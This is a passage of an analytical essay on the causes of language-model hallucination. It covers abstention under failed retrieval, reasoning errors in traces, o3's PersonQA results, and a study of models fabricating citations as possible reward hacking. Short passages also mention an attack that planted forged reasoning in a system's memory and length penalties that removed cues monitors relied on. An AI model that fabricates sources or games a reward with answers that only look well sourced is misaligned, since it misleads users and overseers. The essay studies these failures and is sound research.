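| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 27 | 9.6% | 36.5% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.4 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 0.4 |
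| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 2.8 | 9.6% | 34.6% | 0.3 |

The models abstained on half to three-quarters of the questions with insufficient context, so they were responding to the missing information. But four of the five still gave at least twice as many wrong answers as right ones in that group, and a modest penalty for wrong answers would have made it worthwhile to abstain on the whole group. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern. With sufficient context, the error rates were lower but not negligible, and abstaining on every question would have been a poor remedy for most models. The groups are small, and Claude's 3.2% represents only two answers.

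Şenol and colleagues' test with blacked-out documents showed that newer models handle at least the simplest version of the task well. A blacked-out value is easier to notice than a missing link between two facts, so the result may not hold for harder questions.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given documents. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Most of the drop in abstention was appropriate, though, because the documents contained enough information to answer 77.4% of the questions.

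On larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the context was insufficient, so a developer who made them abstain on all such questions would lose those correct answers. The models filled a gap in the passages from memory, for instance, or had only a few possible answers to choose from. Joren and colleagues therefore combined an automatic rating of whether the context was sufficient with the model's own confidence, and withheld answers with a low combined score. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions that the models still answered. It did not help Gemma on the hardest set, where the model was right only 18% of the time.

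Their attempt to train Mistral 7B to abstain failed. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 HotpotQA examples, after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. Abstention fell from 9.2% to 2%, and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%.

The training data probably explain much of this. About 56% of the examples in the source data had insufficient context, but the researchers changed the answer in only 20% of the training set, so nearly two-thirds of the examples with insufficient context still taught the model to answer. The researchers also kept whichever version of the model gave the most correct answers, a kind of selection that Kalai and colleagues say favours guessing. Wei, Yang and colleagues had better results when they used a reward with a penalty to train Llama to answer from retrieved documents.

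### When a failed search leaves a choice

Kalai and colleagues can reply to critics who point to retrieval that even when a search fails for reasons unrelated to incentives, the model must still either answer or abstain, and binary grading favours answering. This reply works if the model has some signal that the search has failed. The models that Joren and colleagues tested often did abstain when information was missing, and the success of the combined filter shows that a system can abstain more selectively. In these cases, the reward may explain why a model that lacks a good answer because of failed retrieval gives a bad one instead of abstaining.

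Penalising wrong answers doesn't help if the model misreads a passage and is confident in the result, because a confident model should answer even when the penalty is fairly heavy. The published study doesn't report how confident the legal tools were, but its breakdown of causes gives a rough limit on how many hallucinations the tools could have avoided by recognising a failed search. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's hallucinations and inapplicable authority to 23%. At least 57% therefore involved neither, so recognising a failed search would not have prevented most of them. For Lexis+ AI the corresponding minimum is only 15%. Some misreadings may have been low-confidence answers that a penalty would have prevented, so these figures don't measure how many errors better incentives couldn't prevent.

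Legal sources that don't apply pose another difficulty. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. If a system retrieved only the older, overturned case, its documents would contain a definite answer, and Joren and colleagues' definition would count them as sufficient context because it allows for sources that are wrong. The model also needs information that the text alone doesn't provide, such as whether a later court has overruled the case.

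The remedy therefore depends on where the process failed:

| Failure | Possible warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not stored the fact | Low probability, or answers that vary | Search for it, and abstain if the search fails |
| The model has stored the fact but can't recall it | The same, though some failures are consistent | Think first, or choose among candidate answers |
| The model knows the fact but is confidently wrong under one prompt | A different answer to another wording | Compare several wordings, or use a probe |
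| The search missed the relevant passage | A judgement that the context is insufficient | Search again, then abstain if confidence is low |
| The source is out of date or doesn't apply | Its date, its court, or later cases | Check the source's status before using it |
| The model misreads the right passage | A mismatch between claim and passage | Check each claim against the text it cites |

An error penalty in training directly encourages only the abstentions in this table, although it could also make a developer more willing to pay for the other checks. A poorly chosen penalty could hide errors. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system removes citations to cases marked as bad law but leaves the claims in place. If so, lawyers lose the references they need to check the claims most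 likely to be false.

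## False answers from faulty reasoning

A model can also give a false answer when the question contains all the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Kalai and colleagues found that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as six and seven.

### Why models miscount letters

Letter counting, unlike birthdays, follows a simple rule, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount to a poor model of the task. Either this type of model can't represent the rule well, or this particular model hasn't learned it. Language models process text as tokens, chunks often several letters long. DEEPSEEK might reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K, so to count its letters the model must have learned how each chunk is spelled.

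DeepSeek-R1 avoids this problem by spelling the word out before it answers. Kalai and colleagues say that R1 counts letters reliably and infer that, if the two models had similar training data, R1 is the better model for this task. However, their prompt asked for only the number, so V3 had to answer immediately while R1 could work out the count first. V3 might have done better if it could have spelled the word out too.

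"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also considers whether models fail on such questions because the questions are too unlike the training text. This may be why a model answers incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. For letter counting, the paper treats a poor model as the more likely cause because R1 succeeds at the task.

Their theory covers these errors with a version of the pretraining theorem. If each question has C possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and the model can't abstain, then

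error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × (share of statements that the best model of this type sorts wrongly)

Suppose a letter-counting question has eight possible answers, and even the best model of a given type misjudges the truth of 30% of statements such as "There are 2 Ds in LADDER." Any model of that type will give a wrong count at least 2 × 7/8 × 0.3 = 52.5% of the time. The formula contains no grades or rewards, so the theory behind the incentive explanation includes reasoning errors that grading did not create.

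Grading can still affect whether the model gives its wrong count or abstains. The prompt asked for a number only if the model knew it, and V3's answers varied, which suggests some uncertainty. But checking whether two attempts agree would be a weak remedy. If a model only ever answers 2 or 3, two attempts will agree at least half the time, so the check will miss at least half of the errors. Spelling the word out is better because it can produce the right answer.

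### How one wrong step spreads

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, including text it has just written. If it writes a wrong intermediate result, the most likely continuation usually uses that result. Zhang and colleagues called this effect snowballing in 2023, and the OpenAI preprint lists it among the causes of hallucination that earlier researchers proposed.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* works through an example from a public set of reasoning traces, the text that models write while working towards an answer. The task was to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The correct answer is 3, which can be found by replacing each number with its own remainder and dividing the product, 1 × 24 × 27 × 30, by 33. The model got all four remainders wrong, giving 29 for 1024, for example. It used them in its later products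 and answered 27, which was consistent with the rest of the trace.

A model doesn't always build on a wrong step. In another example from the same set, a model had to say which pairs of statements were enough to identify a two-digit number. It correctly found that two of the pairs each gave 43, then wrongly accepted the third pair, whose statements both gave only the difference between the digits. It didn't use that mistake again, but chose an option that contradicted its own earlier results.

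The damage from a longer chain of reasoning depends on how many errors the model corrects. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error, errors occur independently, and any uncorrected error makes the answer wrong. The table shows the chance of a correct answer.

| Number of steps | No errors corrected | Half corrected | 90% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
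| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |

The same assumptions show how a model can become overconfident. After 20 uncorrected steps, its confidence should be 67%, so it should abstain when the penalty is 3. But the last step alone has a 98% chance of following correctly from the earlier ones. A model that uses that figure as its confidence in the whole answer will answer at any penalty below 49. Some confident reasoning errors may therefore be calibration failures, and training with a penalty could make a model less confident after a long calculation.

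Real errors are unlikely to be independent. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* describes a 2025 study by Heyman and Zylberberg that tested reasoning models on graph colouring, which means colouring a set of points so that no two linked points match. The models sometimes invented a link, then reasoned coherently about the wrong graph, so the conclusion could be false even when each deduction was valid. The survey also cites a 2025 audit by Lu and colleagues, in which reasoning models repeated unsupported claims in their traces.

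The survey rates the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate over a chain as limited or mixed. Its most direct evidence that models reuse errors comes from an attack in which researchers planted forged reasoning in a system's memory and the system later relied on it. This shows that reuse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

### o3 and o4-mini on questions about people

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had higher hallucination rates than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that uses publicly available facts. The results appear in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document describing the models and their safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). If reasoning helps models to correct themselves, one might expect newer reasoning models to hallucinate less.

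OpenAI does not say whether its accuracy and hallucination rates are both percentages of all the questions. Its SimpleQA results suggest that they are, because o4-mini's two rates add up to 99%, and OpenAI reported elsewhere that the model abstained on 1% of the questions. The last three rows of the table are based on the assumption that the same is true of PersonQA.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
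|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | ≈37% | ≈8% | ≈16% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | ≈75% | ≈64% | ≈43% |
| Points per 100 questions at L = 1 | ≈31 | ≈26 | ≈−12 |

OpenAI says o4-mini's result is expected, because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It says o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. It adds that more research is needed to understand the cause.

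The figures for o3 are what we would expect under the incentive explanation for a model trained to maximise accuracy. Per 100 questions, o3 gave about 29 more answers than o1, of which 12 were right and 17 wrong. If the two models had the same results on all other questions, o3 was right on 41% of the questions that it answered and o1 skipped. Answering those questions raises the score under binary grading, but lowers it if the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.71 points.

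But the totals would also fit a model that had become worse at some questions. Suppose o3 got ten questions wrong that o1 had got right, and answered 29 that o1 had skipped, getting 22 right and 7 wrong. It could still reach the published totals, but ten of its 17 extra errors would be on questions that o1 could answer, and only seven would come from greater willingness to answer.

Greater willingness to answer cannot fully explain why o4-mini made more errors than o1. It gave about 21 more answers than o1 but got 11 fewer right. Even if it had withheld 21 wrong answers, it would still have made 27 errors to o1's 16. It must also have known less, recalled less or reasoned less well.

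PersonQA is also a poor test of faulty reasoning, because answering a question about a person usually depends more on recalling a fact than on a long deduction. Outsiders can't easily check what went wrong, either. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that OpenAI had shared no further details of the test as far as he could tell. He found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines.

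OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning. Song and colleagues found experimentally that an accuracy reward can make a model abstain less, so the reward is a plausible cause of o3's greater willingness to answer. But o1 abstained more, so reinforcement learning on reasoning does not by itself explain the difference. OpenAI would have to retrain the same model with a different reward to test whether the reward is the cause.

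### Later reasoning models

SimpleQA allows a rough comparison with newer models. The system card lists o1 at 47% correct and 44% hallucinated, and o3 at 49% correct and 51% hallucinated. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5, when given no scoring rule, matched o3's accuracy but made about seven fewer errors per 100 questions, so its error rate was almost the same as o1's.

In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar error rates for different reasons. Gemini answered far more questions correctly, while Opus abstained far more often.

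Hallucination rates in models that reason show no steady trend in either direction. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning. But the later GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* warns against combining scores from different test protocols into one ranking, and the SimpleQA runs may have differed in settings and grading.

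Comparisons within model families are also mixed. The survey cites a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues of 12 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained to reason and the other not. All four models trained on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA. Because the training data, rewards and methods changed together, the study suggests that the training recipe matters but doesn't show which part of it does.

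Comparing a single model with reasoning on and off is cleaner. In a 2026 study of Qwen3, also cited in the survey, the "thinking" mode raised overall accuracy but turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The prompts and sampling settings also differed between the modes, so these changes may not be due to reasoning alone.

The survey found no case among 58 sources in which one specified change, with everything else held equal, improved reasoning and made factual answers less reliable. o3's results are therefore weak support for the claim that better reasoning causes more hallucination. The survey doesn't prove that reasoning training is harmless, because most of the studies were not designed to answer that question.

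### What visible reasoning can establish

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* compares what an evaluator could learn about the remainder problem from the full trace, from a summary, and from the answer alone. In all three cases, the evaluator can redo the calculation and find that the answer should be 3, not 27. But the evaluator needs the full trace to locate the mistake. It shows that the model gave 1024 the wrong remainder and later used it, which a summary that mentions only the method and the answer leaves out.

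Even locating an error takes some judgement. Two members of the survey's laboratory independently labelled 48 full traces and agreed on the location of the first error in 41 of them. The traces were already divided into steps, so disagreement could be greater if each reader had to divide the text too.

A visible mistake in a reasoning trace may have had no effect on the answer. The R1 trace that Kalai and colleagues quote spells DEEPSEEK as "D-E-E-P-S-E-K", leaving out an E, but still gives the correct count of one D. The same spelling would have produced the wrong number of Es. A trace can also look sound when the model reached its answer in some other way, because the trace is itself generated text, not a record of the computation behind the answer.

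To find out whether a reasoning step caused an answer, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes, not just observe that the two go together. In a 2026 study by Gekhman and colleagues that the survey discusses, extra reasoning helped a model recall facts, but reasoning traces containing a wrong fact ended in correct answers less often. The wrong fact might have misled the model, or it might have been a sign of a harder question that the model would have got wrong anyway.

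Reasoning text is even weaker evidence of how training influenced an answer. According to the survey, missing knowledge, an invalid inference and pressure from a reward can all produce the same visible trace. Suppose a model writes "I am not certain, but the answer is probably 1962" in its reasoning and then answers "1962". This is evidence that the model expressed doubt and answered anyway, but we can't tell from it whether a binary reward taught the model to do so, or whether it would have abstained after different training.

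Changing the training can also change how informative the reasoning trace is. The survey cites a 2026 study in which penalizing long reasoning removed cues that helped monitors detect problems, with little loss of accuracy. A cleaner trace therefore does not necessarily indicate better reasoning.

### Whether a penalty encourages checking

Defenders of the incentive explanation have a good reply to the objection about confident reasoning errors. The threshold rule covers only answering and abstaining, but a reasoning model can also check its work first. A penalty for wrong answers makes checking more valuable even when the model is confident enough to answer.

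Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 problems. A check flags six of its ten errors and two of its correct answers, and the model corrects three of the errors. If the scoring penalizes errors, the model abstains on the other five flagged problems, but with no penalty it answers all five because it has nothing to gain by abstaining.

| Error penalty L | Score without the check | Score with the check | Gain |
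|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 93 | 3 |
| 1 | 80 | 87 | 7 |
| 3 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 9 | 0 | 55 | 55 |

Binary grading already rewards a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one. But if checking uses computation worth five points, it is worthwhile in this example only when wrong answers are penalized. The earlier claim that no plausible rubric would catch an error made with 95% confidence is therefore too strong. A penalty of 3 wouldn't make such a model abstain before checking, but it could make checking worthwhile.

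Wei, Yang and colleagues' three-valued reward reduced wrong answers in school mathematics and slightly raised accuracy. More careful checking could explain that result, but so could better initial problem-solving, so it remains unclear whether training produces more checking.

A check also has to use something that the original mistake did not affect. The table applies three kinds of check to the errors described above.

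| Check | Wrong remainders | Option that contradicts the reasoning | Invented link in a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the reasoning | Misses the error | Finds it | Misses it |
| Redo each step from the one before | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Start again from the question | Can find it | Can find it | Can find it |

The first check finds only contradictions, so it misses deductions from an invented link, which contain none. Going back to the question is the most general of the three, but it works only if the model doesn't repeat its mistake. A model that misjudges the spelling of a token may do so on every attempt, and a second copy asked to judge the answer may just agree with the error.

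Outside checks provide stronger evidence. A calculator can test a remainder, a program can count letters, and comparing links with the original list can expose an invented link. These checks also have limits. A program can pass its tests and still fail to do what the user asked, and the survey cites reasoning models that called unavailable tools.

Finding an error doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the audit by Lu and colleagues, a model could accept a correction to one step without changing its final answer. A 2026 study that shares several authors with the survey found that a model may acknowledge a contradiction and leave it unresolved. Training that penalizes wrong final answers should at least discourage this, since the model gets no credit for noticing a problem unless it then corrects its answer or abstains.

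Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, however well models reason, because some questions are inherently unanswerable. Abstaining is the right response to those questions. But questions about the letters in DEEPSEEK or the remainder of a product are answerable. A penalty that taught a model to abstain on them would reduce its false answers without improving its reasoning.

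Developers can target reasoning more directly by rewarding individual steps. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces faulty steps whenever they happen to lead to a correct answer. A 2026 experiment on small models, cited in the survey, found that step rewards and final-answer rewards led to different kinds of mathematical error, according to an automated judge. Incentives can therefore influence reasoning errors even when abstention plays no part. But a grader that checks only whether each step follows from the last would accept valid deductions from an invented link, so it must also check the premises against the original problem.

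## Fabricated citations before and after post-training

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) proposed using invented references as a "model organism" for hallucination research, much as biologists use the fruit fly. They chose references because it is usually easy to check whether a cited paper exists, but hard to show which step of a model's reasoning caused an error.

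A model might invent a reference because it doesn't know a real one, or because its training favoured answers that cite sources. Zain Naboulsi, of the company Sparq, tried to separate these causes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, here by giving answers that only look well sourced. Naboulsi published his hypotheses and analysis plan before he questioned the models.

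### Well-known, obscure and non-existent sources

The study's 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known sources, 100 concern real but obscure sources cited 2 to 49 times, and 100 concern sources that do not exist.

A model can't correctly cite an obscure paper it never memorised or a paper that doesn't exist. Naboulsi reasons that if models fabricate only because they lack knowledge, they should behave similarly in both cases. If training has rewarded fabrication, he expects their behaviour to differ between the two cases, because an honest answer would differ too. His main prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where he thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest.

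This prediction doesn't follow easily from his account of the reward. He assumes that graders favour answers that look well sourced because checking takes a lot of work. But a grader who doesn't check would reward an invented reference equally whether the question concerned an obscure source or a non-existent one. The two cases would differ only if graders did check, because a guess about an obscure source would occasionally be right and be rewarded. If the prediction failed, that would therefore be only weak evidence against the incentive explanation.

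Naboulsi tested 12 checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training. He used four each from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The four were the base model, a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, one trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and the final release.

Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

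- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with an instruction to admit uncertainty about a source rather than guess;
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, which did not mention sources.

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the databases couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation, so answers with no citations counted as not fabricated.

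### More citing, and so more fabrication

Naboulsi estimates that fabrication on obscure questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. It also rose steeply on the other questions. He had predicted a larger rise for obscure sources but did not find one.

The next table covers all questions and prompts. The rows marked ≈ are calculated from the published figures and give the percentage of answers containing citations in which at least one citation was fake.

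| | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Answers with a citation | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Answers with a fake citation | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Fake, as a share of citing answers | ≈44% | ≈58% | ≈64% | ≈66% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | | | | |
| Answers with a citation | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Answers with a fake citation | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
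| Fake, as a share of citing answers | ≈49% | ≈43% | ≈48% | ≈48% |
| **OLMo 2 13B** | | | | |
| Answers with a citation | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| Answers with a fake citation | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Fake, as a share of citing answers | ≈64% | ≈62% | ≈65% | ≈64% |

The OLMo base model had a low rate of fabricated citations because it cited something in only 5% of its answers. Nearly two-thirds of those answers contained a fake citation. Base models often just repeated the prompt rather than declining to answer, so their low rates are not evidence of caution.

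For OLMo and the larger Llama, an answer with citations was about as likely to include a fake one before post-training as after it. Only the smaller Llama became clearly more likely to include a fake citation when it cited sources. The models did, however, cite sources more often after post-training. The comparison is rough because the base and final models may have given citations on different questions. Still, it suggests that post-training mainly made the models more likely to name a source, without a matching improvement in their ability to name a real one.

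Averaged over the three models, the share of answers with a fake citation rose from 7% to 33% after fine-tuning on examples, then to 47% after preference training, where it stayed. Most of the increase came while the models were imitating example answers and nothing was scoring their own. Preference training, in which a judge's tastes directly affect the model, added about 14 of the 40 points. The timing of the rise therefore isn't clear evidence that a reward caused it, though developers may have chosen the examples with test scores in mind, so it doesn't rule out an indirect influence.

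### Changing the prompt without changing the weights

Naboulsi estimates that asking for citations raised fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models, which mostly stopped citing anything.

Each model's weights, and therefore its stored facts, were the same under every prompt, so missing knowledge can't be the whole reason for the rise. It is still part of the reason, since a model that could recall two suitable sources would not need to invent any.

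The table below combines base and post-trained models. The first three columns of figures give the share of answers with a fake citation for each type of question.

| Prompt | Well-known | Obscure | Non-existent | Answers with a citation | Fake, as a share of citing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 16% | 29% | 55% | 68% | ≈50% |
| At least two citations | 45% | 51% | 61% | 67% | ≈78% |
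| Admit uncertainty | 11% | 8% | 14% | 32% | ≈35% |
| Longer answer | 14% | 30% | 68% | 70% | ≈53% |

Requesting citations makes citing answers more likely to include a fake partly because they then contain more citations, any of which could be fake. Answers with citations contained about 1.3 on average when the prompt was only the question, and 2.2 when it asked for at least two. If each citation had the same independent chance of being fake under both prompts, this increase alone would raise the share of citing answers with a fake from 50% to about 70%, which is most of the rise to 78%.

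In post-trained models, fabrication was about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer and 74% when it asked for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the result. On questions about non-existent sources, however, asking for a longer answer produced more fabrication across all the models than asking for citations did.

Allowing the models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication by almost three-quarters for obscure and non-existent sources, but by less than a third for well-known ones. Across all questions, the share of answers with a fake citation fell from about 34% to 11%. The share with citations but no detected fake fell less, from about 34% to 21%, so the models also withheld many good citations. The size of the effect varied widely between checkpoints.

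### Obedience to the request

Post-trained models follow instructions better than base models. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't recall two real ones, it may invent them because it is following the request. Naboulsi acknowledges that this explains his results as well as reward hacking does. Instruction-following also explains why permission to admit uncertainty worked, since a model that follows instructions should follow that one too.

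The obedience and reward explanations overlap, however, because developers reward obedience. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the recipe behind six of the nine post-trained checkpoints. To build the preference data, its developers had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, then chose the answer with the highest average as the preferred one.

Suppose a user asks for two citations and a judge scores two possible answers. In the first, the model admits that it knows of none. This answer gets 2 for helpfulness, 2 for instruction-following, and 5 each for honesty and truthfulness, an average of 3.5. The second answer gives two invented papers. If the judge notices, its scores might be 5, 5, 1 and 1, an average of 3, and the honest answer wins. If the judge doesn't notice, the invented papers could get 5 on everything and win.

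Unlike binary grading, these ratings can give credit for an honest abstention. The problem in this example is that the judge can't recognise a fake citation, and an error penalty would not help if the judge never applied it. *Tulu 3* also includes nearly 20,000 pairs for the smaller model in which the rejected answer breaks one of the prompt's constraints. Such pairs could teach a model to supply two citations whenever a user asks for two, even though no one intended to reward fake ones.

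### Do evaluators prefer more citations?

Naboulsi also tested whether a crude evaluator would favour the post-trained models. He trained a simple classifier on four features of an answer's citations: their number, their format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. He then tested it on pairs of answers from OLMo, which were not in its training data, and it rated the final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of cases.

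Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. Among pairs with equal numbers, the rate fell to 52%, and most of those pairs were ties. How convincing the citations looked therefore had little effect on the classifier's output.

The test is weak evidence about real rewards. The training data consisted of Llama answers, half from base models and half from post-trained ones, with no human ratings mentioned. If the classifier learned to tell the two groups apart, as this design suggests, its preference for citations shows only that post-trained models in both families cite more.

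Studies of human preferences give mixed evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by users who compared two answers from models with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a smaller sample, irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, but we would expect them if many users don't open the links.

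Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found the opposite among researchers who judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Of four language models acting as judges, two showed no clear preference about the number of citations, while Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, strongly preferred fewer.

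Whether extra citations earn a reward therefore seems to depend on the judge. Both studies used systems that retrieve documents, so neither directly shows how people or reward models treat references a model invents from memory.

### A signal of fabrication in hidden states

Naboulsi also looked for an internal signal that a reference is fake. He used the final version of the smaller Llama and read its hidden states over the words of each citation.

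A probe trained on general true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.95 on other statements of the same kind, but 0.43 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations scored 0.89 on citations from questions it had not seen, and did almost as well with the questions about well-known sources left out. A comparison based on how readily the base model cited anything for a question scored only 0.52, so this measure of difficulty doesn't explain the result.

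These findings are evidence against the claim that models have no usable signal, but they also show how narrow a signal can be. A detector trained on ordinary facts would not have helped a developer identify fake references. The result comes from one small model, whose weights Naboulsi had compressed to fit his computer. He planned to test a 70-billion-parameter model but couldn't afford to.

Agrawal and colleagues found a related signal without reading hidden states. In several separate sessions, they asked each model who wrote a paper it had cited. The answers often changed between sessions when the paper was invented, but were often correct when it was real.

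### Three more checkpoints

If the extra rise on obscure questions was as large as Naboulsi had predicted, the original test had only a 73% chance of detecting it. After finding no extra rise, he noticed that he had tested fewer checkpoints than planned. He added another post-trained version of the larger Llama and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 72B, under a rule he fixed before collecting their answers.

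The chance of detecting the predicted effect rose to 83%, but the effect still didn't appear, and the estimate was slightly negative. This result makes a targeted rise on obscure questions less likely, though that prediction was only weakly connected to the incentive explanation.

The larger effect, in post-trained models, held up. Asking for citations raised their fabrication rate from 35.2% to 74.9%. The fall in base models nearly disappeared because of Qwen. Asking for citations reduced fabrication in the other three base models but raised Qwen's rate from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Qwen may have learned the habit before formal post-training, since a developer can label a model "base" after training it on text that already resembles an assistant's answers.

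### How far to trust the figures

Naboulsi paid for the study himself. He alone labelled the citations used to check the automatic judge, so the study doesn't measure how often another reader would have disagreed with him. Measured against his labels, about a fifth of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts were wrong, and the judge missed about a fifth of the fabricated citations.

The database lookups caused a larger problem by confirming fake citations as real. Naboulsi checked 20 confirmed citations and found that eight were fake. He then had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations. This correction raised the fabrication rate for the original post-trained models asked for citations from 57% to 74%. The main effects have the same direction with or without the correction, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates.

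The models Naboulsi compared have between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and none is a closed frontier model. They had no search tool, unlike the legal research products that Magesh and colleagues tested. Most importantly, developers had already trained the models and Naboulsi didn't change the reward, so the comparison can't show whether the reward caused the fabrication.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

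Researchers could separate the effect of reward from that of obedience by training several copies of one fine-tuned model on the same questions, each with a different reward. The points below are for answers to requests for a source.

| Training reward | Real, relevant citation | Invented citation | Admits it knows no source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checked, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
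| Checked, with a penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Obedience only | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

The last copy would be rewarded only for following unrelated instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. If it fabricated as much as the unchecked copy when asked for citations, a general tendency to follow instructions would be enough to explain the fabrication. If the unchecked copy fabricated much more, the reward for citations would have a separate effect.

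The reward that checks citations but doesn't penalize false ones is the closest to binary grading. Under it, guessing would occasionally earn a point on questions about obscure sources, but never on questions about non-existent ones. If the incentive explanation is right, this reward should increase fabrication more on the obscure questions, and adding a penalty should then reduce fabrication. Researchers would also need to count the real citations each copy gave.

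Developers can already build a reward that checks citations when the model can read the sources. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes one for systems that search for documents. The reward measures the share of cited identifiers that match retrieved passages, and uses a language model to rate whether each claim's cited passages support it fully, partly or not at all. An invented identifier fails the first check because it matches no retrieved passage.

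Citations from memory are harder to check, because the grader has to search all published work. In one sample of 50, Naboulsi's database lookups alone matched his own labels only 46% of the time. A reward that noisy could train the wrong behavior, as the judge's mistakes about former capitals did in Yue and Vance's experiment. If a checker often failed to find real court cases, for example, a model could learn to stop citing cases, including the ones it knew.
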